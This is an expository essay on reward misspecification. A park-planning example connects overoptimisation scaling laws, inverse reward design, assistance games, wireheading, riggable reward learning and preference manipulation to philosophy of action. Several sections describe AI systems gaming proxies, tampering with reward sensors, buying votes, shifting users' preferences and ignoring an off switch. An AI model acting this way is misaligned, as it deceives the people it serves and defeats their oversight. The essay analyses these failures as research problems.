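Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimise a language model more and more strongly against a reward model. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. In the park example, the proxy score corresponds to V and the gold score to P.

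The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score climbed, peaked and fell. One method they used was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. With that method, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the drift, and α and β depend on the proxy. Early on, the gain αd dominates, but the loss βd² grows faster. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose this formula after looking at runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with β log d in place of βd. Larger proxies and more training data both led to better gold scores.

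The equal-noise case can't explain the fall, because in that case a higher V always means a higher expected P. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Kwa and colleagues add that thin-tailed, independent errors wouldn't produce a fall either, so they suspect the errors and the true values depend on each other. A drift penalty didn't help much in these experiments. It had about the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

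The experiment treats the gold model as the truth, so it can't detect mistakes in the ratings themselves. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp the ball. If the gold model had given that hand a high score, it would have counted as a success.

Later work largely supports this pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimisation as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

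Better judges may not solve the problem. Some developers now use generative reward models, which write out a verdict and can give reasons for it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers already distinguish a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons from the performance of a language model trained against it. It adds that an evaluator that reasons better isn't necessarily more robust to overoptimisation.

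The clearest revision concerns the amount of data. Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how it matters, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly in line with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and in their model they tell you nothing about any others. The most anyone can do with them is find the best of those 2M answers, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. On this rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling by only about 41%. The permitted drift should also grow only with the logarithm of M, since going beyond that risks overoptimisation.

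They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted closely, though for the smallest proxy a plain log M fitted about as well. They again used labels from a model and left tests with human preferences to future work.

### Good results and the wrong reasons

These results are about whether residents benefit. Most of them would be the same whatever the system's reasons for choosing a plan, so we still can't tell from a good park which system chose it.

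A bad park doesn't prove that the system was only maximising votes. The estimator tries to find the park that residents prefer, but suppose it assumes normally distributed noise in a city where leaflets go viral. It will then treat a million shares as very strong evidence of what residents want, and propose the same mediocre plan as the vote-maximiser.

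## What changes when votes are treated as evidence?

A million shares mislead the estimator only because it makes a wrong assumption about how leaflets spread. If the city corrects that assumption, the estimator will stop trusting the shares. The vote-maximiser would use the same correction to collect more of them, because it follows a different rule:

- vote-maximiser: choose the action a with the highest E[votes | a]
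- estimator: choose the action a with the highest E[U(a) | votes so far and how they came about]

E stands for an average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability, and U(a) is a number for how well the result of action a would satisfy residents' preferences. To apply its rule, the estimator needs an *observation model*, an assumption about how likely each vote is, given what people prefer and how the city asked them. It also needs a *prior*, meaning the probabilities it gives to different preferences before it sees any votes. Bayes' rule combines these into a *posterior*, the probabilities after the votes:

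P(preferences | votes) ∝ P(votes | preferences, how the city asked) × P(preferences)

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

### Nine out of ten against 850 out of 1,000

Suppose 10 residents have seen plan A and 9 approved of it, while 1,000 residents have seen plan B and 850 approved. If the city scores the system on the approval rate in these polls, the vote-maximiser picks A because its approval rate is 90%, compared with 85% for B.

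The estimator has to work out the rate among all residents. Say it starts with a uniform prior, on which every true rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and assumes that the city picked the respondents at random. Its estimate, the average of the posterior, is then

(approvals + 1) / (people asked + 2)

This gives 10/12, or about 0.833, for A and 851/1,002, or about 0.849, for B, so the estimator picks B.

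On these assumptions, there is only a 51% chance that A is really the more popular plan. There is also about a 6% chance that A's true approval rate is below 65%, and practically no chance of that for B. The comparison also depends on the prior. If the city's earlier plans had averaged 90% approval, and the estimator gave that history as much weight as ten votes, its estimates would be 0.90 for A and 0.85 for B. If the ten people who saw plan A were friends of the architect, their approval would be very weak evidence of the plan's popularity under any prior.

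A vote-maximiser can also reason this way. If the city scores it on a final vote of all residents, it has to forecast that vote, and with the same assumptions it will get the same two numbers and pick B. Both systems can learn from past votes, but they can choose differently when something wins an option more votes without making the park better for residents.

### The score as evidence

The estimator can also treat its own score as evidence. When the city decided to score the system on votes, its architects drew all the pictures. Maximising votes would then have led to the right park whether the city cared about votes themselves or only about votes for accurate pictures. The choice of score is therefore almost no evidence about whether the city would want a false lake.

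Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this idea into a method. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a particular reward function if it leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the setting she has in mind:

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × E[true reward under w* | the robot follows w̃ in M])

Here w̃ is the reward she wrote, w* is the reward she cares about, and M is the setting she had in mind. The number β measures how good she is at writing rewards. At β = 0 she writes them at random, so w̃ provides no information about w*. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely values of w* from w̃.

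The experiment used a simulated world called Lavaland, where a robot crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. In the harder version, the designer's reward gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She forgot about lava, which didn't appear on the training map but covered 5% of the test map. The robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. A robot that took the reward literally entered lava in a larger share of runs than one that treated the reward as evidence.

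Both robots did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The evidence-based robot's inference was harder because it had to use a reward calculated from the raw numbers to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels. In another version, the robot had two sensors whose readings had always matched in training. Lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other, and the evidence-based robot went to a target that registered as one on both.

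This caution came from how the robot chose its route, not from the estimator's rule. Since the training map had no lava, w̃ is equally consistent with a true reward that penalises lava and one that favours it. If the two average out to zero, a robot that maximises expected reward will treat lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample several possible true rewards and choose the route with the best worst-case result across them. They acknowledge that such a robot will also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold that the designer never mentioned, and suggest that it ask her when it's unsure. The park system could likewise ask the council before drawing a lake.

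The method also assumes that the designer's mistakes aren't systematic. A city that forgets drainage every time it writes a score would violate that assumption.

### Assistance games

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell proposes machines whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. The machines start out uncertain what those preferences are and, while they work, keep learning about them from what people do. He contrasts this with the algorithms that choose posts on social media, which typically maximise clicks and, he argues, learn to make people's clicking more predictable.

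The formal version is an *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot act in the same world and both receive the same reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

which depends on the state of the world s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and her preferences θ. Only she knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as it watches her. It doesn't take on her preferences as its own. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that sees its owner wanting coffee in the morning. The robot should learn to make coffee for her, not to want coffee.

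In another example, a person makes two office supplies, then a robot makes many more. She can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. After seeing her choice, the robot does best by acting as though θ equalled the mean of its posterior.

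Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, she earns 1.02, but the robot takes her to be a staple lover and makes 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she earns only 1.00, but a robot that expects her to teach it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. Her choice is partly meant to teach the robot, so a robot that treats it only as an attempt to get what she wants will misinterpret it.

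The same could happen in the park poll. A resident who knows that the system treats ticks as evidence might tick only the woodland, though she would approve of all three parks, to show how much more she likes it. With many residents, such messages may also be dishonest. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that impossibility theorems about voting apply here, so people may gain by misrepresenting what they want. They study games in which a person has to live with the option she picks before the robot acts, so she has something to lose by lying. A resident gives up nothing when she ticks a box in the poll, so the city has less reason to trust her tick.

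Uncertainty also gives a machine a reason to accept being stopped. Suppose the estimator assigns a 60% chance to the plaza benefiting residents by 10 units and a 40% chance to it harming them by 20. Building it has an expected value of −2. Proposing it to a mayor who knows what residents prefer, and who will veto it if it's harmful, has an expected value of 6, because her veto would reflect information the estimator lacks.

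This argument relies on the system's model being right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a game in which a robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky action worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the robot values the risky action at 54 when θ is 1. A robot with this error always takes the risky action, whatever the person tells it. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games, and the result is −50 each time, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no game can yield more than 2, the person is better off not playing.

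An off switch doesn't help if the faulty robot treats an order to stop as advice, because it interprets the order through the wrong formula. Carey shows that wiring the robot to obey the switch raises the average to 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid the situations in which the switch works. The earlier theorems assumed that the robot had the correct posterior, but an off switch is most useful when the posterior is wrong.

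For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny settings, usually with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant can't see the plan of the house and has to infer it from what its partner builds. In tests with a simulated partner, the assistant raised the share of the house completed from about 71% to 80% and reduced the partner's own building actions from 200 to 158. Real players also needed fewer actions, and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built the walls too high and its partner broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

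Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how developers could train language models with assistance games instead of human ratings. They argue that the assistant would then gain nothing by fooling a rater, and would have a reason to ask questions when a request is unclear. Success in Minecraft is only modest evidence for this, because the training program there could calculate the reward from the hidden plan of the house, and developers have no equivalent record of what a chatbot's user wants. Developers would also need a realistic model of how users behave, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate may work badly with them.

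### What behaviour leaves open

A resident who wants shade and a resident who wants quiet will both tick the woodland. However often they do, the system can't learn from their ticks which resident wants shade and which wants quiet. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related result for assistance games. If every action that is best for a person's true goal is also best for some rival goal, a robot that assumes she acts optimally may never become certain of the true goal, no matter how long it watches. A new question could help, such as whether each resident would like a shady park beside a motorway.

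New questions can't solve a deeper version of the problem. To infer what someone wants from what she does, you need to know how she turns wants into actions, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call her planner. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proves that any set of preferences fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A resident who always ticks the woodland may love it and choose well. Or she may hate it and always choose what she hates, or have no preferences and tick it out of fixed habit. All three explanations predict the same ticks in every possible poll.

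Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't favour the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour. Reversing both her preferences and her planner, the process that turns preferences into actions, gives an explanation of about the same length with the opposite conclusion about what she wants. Other absurd explanations are even shorter, because they don't have to describe a realistic mixture of good judgement and human error. Without further assumptions, a system that acts on its best guess can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

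The estimator still needs a judgement about which actions count as mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They don't think the task is hopeless, since people often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Most people would agree that residents who ticked the plaza for its false lake made a mistake, but the estimator's makers have to supply that assumption.

They may also be wrong to assume that there is a single answer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. A resident with a preferential gap has no such function to estimate.

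### Votes that the system produces

Suppose the system can give a free ice cream to everyone who votes for the plaza. This adds votes without changing which park anyone wants. Before the poll, the estimator's probability that residents prefer the plaza to the woodland is 40%. Without ice cream, the plaza has a 90% chance of winning the poll if residents prefer it and a 20% chance if they don't. With ice cream, those chances rise to 98% and 93%.

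| | Chance that the plaza wins | Chance that residents prefer it, if it wins | Chance that residents prefer it, if it loses | Average of the last two, weighted by how often each happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ice cream | 48% | 75% | 8% | 40% |
| Ice cream | 95% | 41% | 16% | 40% |

The vote-maximiser buys the ice cream because it nearly doubles the plaza's chance of winning. A win with ice cream is very weak evidence for the estimator, raising its estimate only from 40% to 41%.

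The last column isn't a coincidence. Before an agent sees any votes v, the posterior it should expect, averaged over the possible results, equals its prior. For any action a,

Σ P(v | a) × P(θ | v, a) = Σ P(v, θ | a) = P(θ | a) = P(θ)

where the sums run over all possible results. The last step holds because the action doesn't change what people want. An agent can expect to learn something from a poll, but it can't expect to learn that residents prefer the plaza, since if it expected that, it should already believe it.

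The estimator can even do worse by buying votes. Suppose building the plaza instead of the woodland would benefit residents by 100 units if they prefer it and harm them by 100 if they don't. Without ice cream, the estimator builds the plaza only if it wins the poll, for an average gain of 24 units. With ice cream, the plaza probably isn't the better park even if it wins, so the estimator builds the woodland regardless of the result and gains nothing from the poll. The estimator might still pay for a campaign that makes votes more informative, such as free tours of similar parks.

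The protection disappears if the estimator ignores the ice cream when it interprets the votes. It would then treat a win as 75% evidence for the plaza, even though it knows that a win is almost certain. Its average estimate after the poll would be 72%, and it would expect to gain about 48 units if it bought ice cream, compared with 24 if it didn't.

Treating reward as evidence achieves nothing if an agent can fake the evidence and then accept it as real. Everitt and Hutter (2016) show this in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, where *wireheading* means tampering with one's own reward signal. They imagine a chess program that treats reward as evidence of what its makers want. It assigns a two-thirds probability to their valuing a loss at −1 and a one-third probability to their valuing it at +1. A neutral result is worth 0 either way. If the program can tamper with its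 reward sensor, it will lose on purpose and set the sensor to read +1, which it then treats as proof that its makers wanted it to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does.

Their remedy is to restrict what the agent may do. For each state s that an action might lead to, the agent makes two forecasts. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r, and C(r | s) is the probability that it would observe r if the reward honestly reported how good the state is. It may take the action only if

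B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

The ice cream would fail this test, because the system forecasts a 95% chance of a win when honest votes would give it 48%. Once the agent keeps to permitted actions, its expected posterior equals its prior, and the value of an action becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

summed over states s and over the possible utility functions u that its makers might have. The observed reward has dropped out of the formula, so the agent has nothing to gain by faking it. In the chess example, it now values losing at −1/3 and stops trying to lose. Its designers don't have to list every forbidden trick in advance, though they do have to give it forecasts B and C that agree whenever the signal is honest.

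Everitt and Hutter tried this in a small simulation with 20 states and 10 possible utility functions. The ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state that gave a false maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent's permitted actions led only to states with an undistorted signal. Their theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward, so it would have to be extended before it could apply to a system that runs repeated polls. The approach also can't stop other people from tampering with the signal, as the developer could still do by mailing out his picture of the lake.

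### Learning that the agent can't steer

A system can also bias what it learns by choosing whom to ask. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which a parent recommends. Being a banker earns an easy reward of 10, and being a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*, because the agent's actions change what it should expect to learn.

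In their simulation, an agent collects money or a stethoscope on a small grid, losing 0.1 reward per move, and can visit a parent first. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". Until the agent asks, it treats banker and doctor as equally likely, even though it can predict the answer. So it goes straight to the money without asking and calculates its reward as 4.9, while its true reward is −0.1. An agent that took the predictable answer into account would have received 0.9. A park system with the same flaw might avoid polling residents because it expected them to choose the plan that was harder to deliver.

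A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change the reward function it should expect to end up with. This is the expected-posterior rule again, and it is too weak. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

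Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if it works by finding out facts that the agent's actions can't change:

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

where R is a reward function, the history is everything the agent has done and seen, and the sum runs over the possible worlds μ. The agent's actions can affect which facts it discovers, but not what those facts imply about R.

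They also give a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which is to have the agent maximise the reward that people would have chosen if they had never switched it on. The city could tell its system to aim for the park that residents would have approved from the architects' pictures if the system had never existed. Handing out ice cream would then be pointless, because the system would learn nothing from it about how residents would have voted in that case.

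This protects residents from the system, but it doesn't guarantee that the imaginary poll is a good guide. If the city instead used whatever poll would have taken place without the system, the developer's mailing would distort that poll too. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the city would have to define the poll carefully in advance and couldn't simply correct the definition later.

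### When the system changes what people want

The ice cream did not change residents' preferences. Suppose the system could instead run years of advertising that made them truly love paved plazas. P(θ | a) would no longer equal P(θ), so the last step of the proof would fail. The estimator could then expect to gain by running the advertisements, even if its estimates were accurate, because residents really would prefer a plaza that is cheap and easy to build.

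Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at the time will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person's preferences can change only once and irreversibly. If the person's best long-run average rating is higher after the change than before it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

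Planning less far ahead isn't a reliable remedy. A short-sighted system may show people clickbait because it doesn't account for their later loss of trust in its recommendations. Another option is to choose which of a person's preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this, five of which illustrate how difficult the choice is.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
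|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | The system may influence her however it likes, if she approves afterwards |
| The person's at the start | The system may hold her to wishes she has outgrown |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help her to develop better preferences |
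| Every judgement she might come to have | The system often can't do anything |

A system that counts only a person's initial preferences has no reason to make that person easier to please, but it may keep serving an ambition after it makes the person miserable. In one example, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The system will encourage him to become one and to continue, even after he comes to hate the life and rates every further step at −10.

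Carroll and colleagues compare the standard way of training language models on human feedback to going by the person's judgement at the end, because raters compare answers after reading them. Unless developers take special measures, training can reward a model for anything in an answer that wins the rater over, such as flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out inconvenient information. An observation model that corrects for honest mistakes won't fix this if the answer has changed what the rater wants.

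We can't tell from the mathematics which changes are objectionable. If Bob's system were offering swimming lessons that he dreaded at first and later loved, the numbers could be the same. Carroll and colleagues consider a rule that avoids having to say which influence is legitimate. Under this rule, the system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. The rule would forbid a leaflet that turned woodland lovers into plaza lovers and so changed which park the city built. It would also forbid a leaflet with the opposite effect, even if that leaflet only told people truthfully how hot the plaza would get in August.

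## What makes an action a response to someone's preference?

When the city's architects draw accurate pictures, the estimator and the vote-maximiser both propose the woodland, partly because residents like woodland. That isn't enough to show that both systems acted on the residents' preference. People often do what someone wants for reasons that have little to do with her wanting it, and philosophers have long tried to work out what else it takes to act for a particular reason.

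### The honest shopkeeper

Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), describes a shopkeeper in a busy town who charges everyone the same price, so a child pays no more than an experienced buyer. His customers get an honest deal, but he keeps his prices fair because it's good for trade. Kant concludes that he acts neither from duty nor from affection for his customers. Velleman contrasts him with a second shopkeeper, who would like to shortchange people and gives the right change only because morality forbids cheating.

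Kant calls good behaviour on the wrong grounds "contingent and precarious", because the same grounds will lead to bad behaviour in other circumstances. At a roadside stall where no customer ever comes back, the first shopkeeper would have every reason to overcharge the child. Similarly, the vote-maximiser's aim gives it reason to behave well while the architects draw the pictures, but to behave badly once it draws its own.

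Kant's standard for when an action has moral worth is stricter than the park case requires. He denies moral worth even to someone who helps others because he enjoys seeing them happy, though such a person plainly responds to their needs. The city only has to decide whether residents' preferences were the system's reason for choosing the woodland, not whether the system deserves esteem.

Reliability alone can't settle whether an action is a response to someone's preference. If the city permanently bars the vote-maximiser from touching the pictures, its good behaviour is no longer precarious, but it still chooses the woodland to get votes. Similarly, a shopkeeper who is honest for the money still has that motive if his town never empties.

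### Causes, and the wrong kind of cause

A resident wants to speak up for the woodland at a council meeting, and she also wants to see a friend who will be there. Either would be a good reason to go, but she goes only to see her friend. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person acts for a reason only if that reason causes the action. In this case, only the resident's wish to see her friend causes her to go.

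Now suppose a park system has a file showing that residents prefer the woodland, but picks the woodland because it's the cheapest plan. It would have picked the same plan if somebody had deleted the file. It had the residents' preference on record and did what they wanted, but the preference played no part in the choice. (Whether a machine can have reasons in the full sense is a separate dispute. Here, a system's reasons are simply whatever information and aims produce its choice.)

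Davidson also saw that causation isn't enough. Suppose a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. He didn't let go on purpose, even though the belief and desire that caused his hands to loosen are the ones he would have cited if he had. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Davidson thought that the reason has to cause the action in the right way, but despaired of spelling out what that way is. *On deviant causal chains* holds that a general criterion is unnecessary.

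The park system could go wrong in the same way as the climber. Suppose it aims to propose whatever residents prefer, and it has collected thousands of comments in favour of the woodland. The comments overload its memory, so it proposes the first plan in its list, which happens to be the woodland. Residents' preferences caused the proposal, but it fits the system's aim only by luck. Thousands of comments in favour of the plaza would also have overloaded its memory, and it would still have proposed the woodland.

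We could repair this by requiring that the proposal would have changed if the preference had been different, but that is not enough. Suppose an engineer notices the overload, reads the residents' comments herself and types in whichever plan they favour. The proposal now varies with what residents want, but the engineer is the one responding to them.

Some philosophers draw a different lesson from such cases. Harry Frankfurt held that a movement is an action because the agent guides it while it happens, whatever set it off. The climber isn't guiding his hands as they open. On this approach, we should look at what a system corrects for as it goes along. If a late survey showed that residents had misread the plans, the estimator would stop the printers and reconsider, whereas the vote-maximiser would stop them only if the survey changed its forecast of the vote.

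In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that one action has many true descriptions and can be intentional under some but not others. A man sawing a plank may also be sawing his neighbour's plank and making a lot of sawdust. He means to saw the plank, but he may not know that it belongs to his neighbour.

Proposing the woodland may likewise be described as proposing the plan that will get the most votes, proposing the plan that residents prefer, and using up the local nursery's stock of oak saplings. Anscombe finds the descriptions that matter by asking "Why?" The estimator chose the woodland because residents prefer it. A simple vote-maximiser that has learned only that green pictures win votes chose it because its picture is green. The vote-maximiser gives residents what they prefer, but its action is not intentional under that description.

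A more sophisticated vote-maximiser is harder to classify. The residents' preference is one of its reasons for choosing the woodland, but only because people tend to vote for what they prefer.

### The waiter

A waiter brings a guest soup because she wants it. He would rather be at home and does the job for the wages, but her wanting soup explains why he brings her that rather than the fish. He therefore acts on her preference, whatever his further motive.

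The waiter doesn't act for her sake. Edlich and Vandieken, in *Acting on Behalf of Another*, illustrate the difference with two cases. In the first, Sally drops her pencil, and John hands it back because he's kind and cares about her. In the second, Chris hands it back because he's about to ask her a favour and wants her in a good mood. Both do Sally the same service, but only John acts for her sake, because that requires concern for her interests. The waiter is like Chris. Someone can also act for another person's sake without doing what that person wants, as when a friend hides a smoker's cigarettes for the smoker's own good.

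The sophisticated vote-maximiser looks a lot like the waiter, since it also gives people what they want in order to get something else. If that's enough to count as acting on a preference, this system acts on residents' preferences whenever the pictures are accurate and residents vote for what they like.

But the waiter's wages don't affect which dish he brings, because he earns the same for soup as for fish. They explain why he follows orders at all, and the order determines the dish. For the vote-maximiser, every choice depends on votes. Suppose the woodland would get 620 votes. The system proposes the woodland if the plaza with its false lake would get 619, and the plaza if it would get 621, even though residents want the same things from a park in both cases.

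Suppose a restaurant pays a waiter only a pound for each guest who ticks "satisfied" on a card, and a guest orders sole. If the kitchen has sole, he brings it because she wants it and will tick the card when she gets it. If the sole has run out, he brings her plaice and calls it sole, because she can't taste the difference and will still tick the card. He acts on her preference in the first case, but he has no policy of doing so, and she can't tell from a good dinner which fish she was served. If a bone catches in her throat after she has ticked the card, a waiter who cares only about ticks has no reason to fetch her water, unless she might withdraw the tick.

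The difference between the salaried waiter and the vote-maximiser is partly a matter of degree. The waiter would probably bring the wrong dish too if someone offered him £1,000 to do it, and we don't conclude that he never acts on what guests want. But such bribes are rare, and he would know that he was failing at his job by taking one. The vote-maximiser's only job is to get votes, so it treats a false lake and a better park as two ways of doing that job, and picks whichever works better.

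A waiter who mishears "soup" as "sole" makes an honest mistake and brings a dish the customer didn't order. Philosophers disagree about whether you can act for a reason that turns out to be false, so some would say he acted on her preference and others that he only tried to. Either way, he will take the sole back when she points out the mistake, because he was trying to bring what she wanted. An estimator with a bad observation model makes a similar mistake. It may propose the same plaza as the vote-maximiser, but it would treat evidence that residents don't want a plaza as a correction, even if the plaza would still win the vote.

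### Does the agent have to think about preferences?

The agents so far have all had some idea that somebody wants something. But a system might choose the woodland for its shade, which is also what residents like about it, without representing anyone's preferences. Philosophers have similarly argued over whether a person who does the right thing must do it because it's right.

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) starts from Kant's example of a shopkeeper who charges fair prices but cares only about profit. You don't have to accept Kant's theory to agree that he earns no special praise for those prices. Arpaly separates how desirable an action is, which may depend only on its results, from how much credit the agent deserves for it. Giving to charity may do the same good whether the donor wants to make people happier or pay less tax, but the first donor deserves more praise.

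On Arpaly's view, credit depends on responding to moral reasons, which a person can do without knowing that they are moral reasons. The usual example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Metapsychology's review of Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue* notes that the conflict between Huck's racist beliefs and his kindness to Jim makes it unlikely that he is following any explicit principle. He seems to be responding to Jim himself. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people aren't always clearly aware of the reasons they respond to.

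The novel doesn't fully support this reading. Near the end, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's elaborate and pointless game of freeing Jim, which prolongs Jim's captivity. If Huck was really responding to Jim's humanity on the river, it's strange that he stops so easily here.

Julia Markovits defended a more general principle in 2010, the Coincident Reasons Thesis. It says that an action has moral worth if the reasons that move the agent are the same as the reasons that make the action right. Someone who pulls a child out of a pond because the child is drowning meets this standard, even without any thought about duty. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, argues instead that the agent must care about doing what's right and know that the action is right. This view can credit people who act well on someone else's moral advice, since they may know that an action is right without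 grasping why, but it makes it harder to credit Huck, who thinks he's doing wrong. In a later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly argues against giving credit for both kinds of motive, a compromise many philosophers would like to make.

In the park example, the shade-seeking system is like Huck. It responds to what makes the woodland attractive, without taking into account that residents find it attractive. But the comparison only goes so far, because the reasons for rescuing a drowning child don't depend on whether anyone cares about drowning, whereas shade is a reason to build this park for these residents only as long as they want it. If a run of cold, wet summers made residents want sun instead, a system that just seeks shade would keep proposing the woodland, because it was never responding to their preferences, even if it seemed to be for a few years.

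The agent doesn't need the concept of a preference to do better than this. A two-year-old whose baby sister is crying may bring her the bear she always reaches for. He has no theory of her mind, but if she started reaching for the rabbit, he would bring the rabbit. He needs some way of registering what she wants, and it has to control what he fetches.

To apply Markovits's thesis to the park, we need to know why the city should build what residents prefer. If the reason is that it's their park and they should decide, then the estimator has the right reason when it considers only that they prefer the woodland, as the waiter does when he brings soup without wondering why anyone would want it. If the reason is that shade protects elderly people from the heat, then a system that considers shade is closer to having the right reason. The resident who ticked the plaza for the trees in its picture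 needs a system that can consider both shade and her preferences, since one that has information about shade but not about her wanting it has no reason to give her any.

### Acting on someone's behalf

The waiter acts on the guest's preference, but he doesn't speak for her or make decisions in her place. SciPod's *Being on Someone's Side* summarises the philosopher Neil Roughley's argument that acting on someone's behalf isn't the same as benefiting them. If you clean a shared kitchen, your flatmates benefit, but you haven't necessarily cleaned it on their behalf. To do that, you would have to stand in for them in some way.

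On Edlich and Vandieken's account, an agent acts on another person's behalf when the claims, duties or powers that the agent acts on derive from that person's own, and the action couldn't be the action it is without them. A lawyer who demands money for a client, for example, relies on the client's claim to the money. Acting on someone's behalf depends on the agent's standing, not on whether the agent cares about the person. Even a lawyer who damages a client's interests may be acting on the client's behalf.

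Edlich and Vandieken describe two ways of acting on someone's behalf. A representative takes over part of the person's position. While a proxy holds your vote, for example, the proxy can cast it and you can't. A supporter backs the person without taking over any of their position. In one example, a man on the metro insults Sarah with a racist remark, and she pretends not to have heard. Another passenger, Kyle, suspects she would rather let it pass, but he confronts the man anyway. Edlich and Vandieken hold that Kyle speaks on Sarah's behalf even though he goes against her wishes, because his demand rests on her claim not to be insulted. Whether he should have spoken is a separate question.

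Each of the three relationships can therefore occur without the other two:

| Case | Acts on the person's preference | Acts for the person's sake | Acts on the person's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A waiter brings a guest soup to earn his wages | Yes | No | No |
| A friend hides a smoker's cigarettes | No | Yes | No |
| A lawyer with full authority signs a settlement that her client dislikes, to get home early | No | No | Yes |

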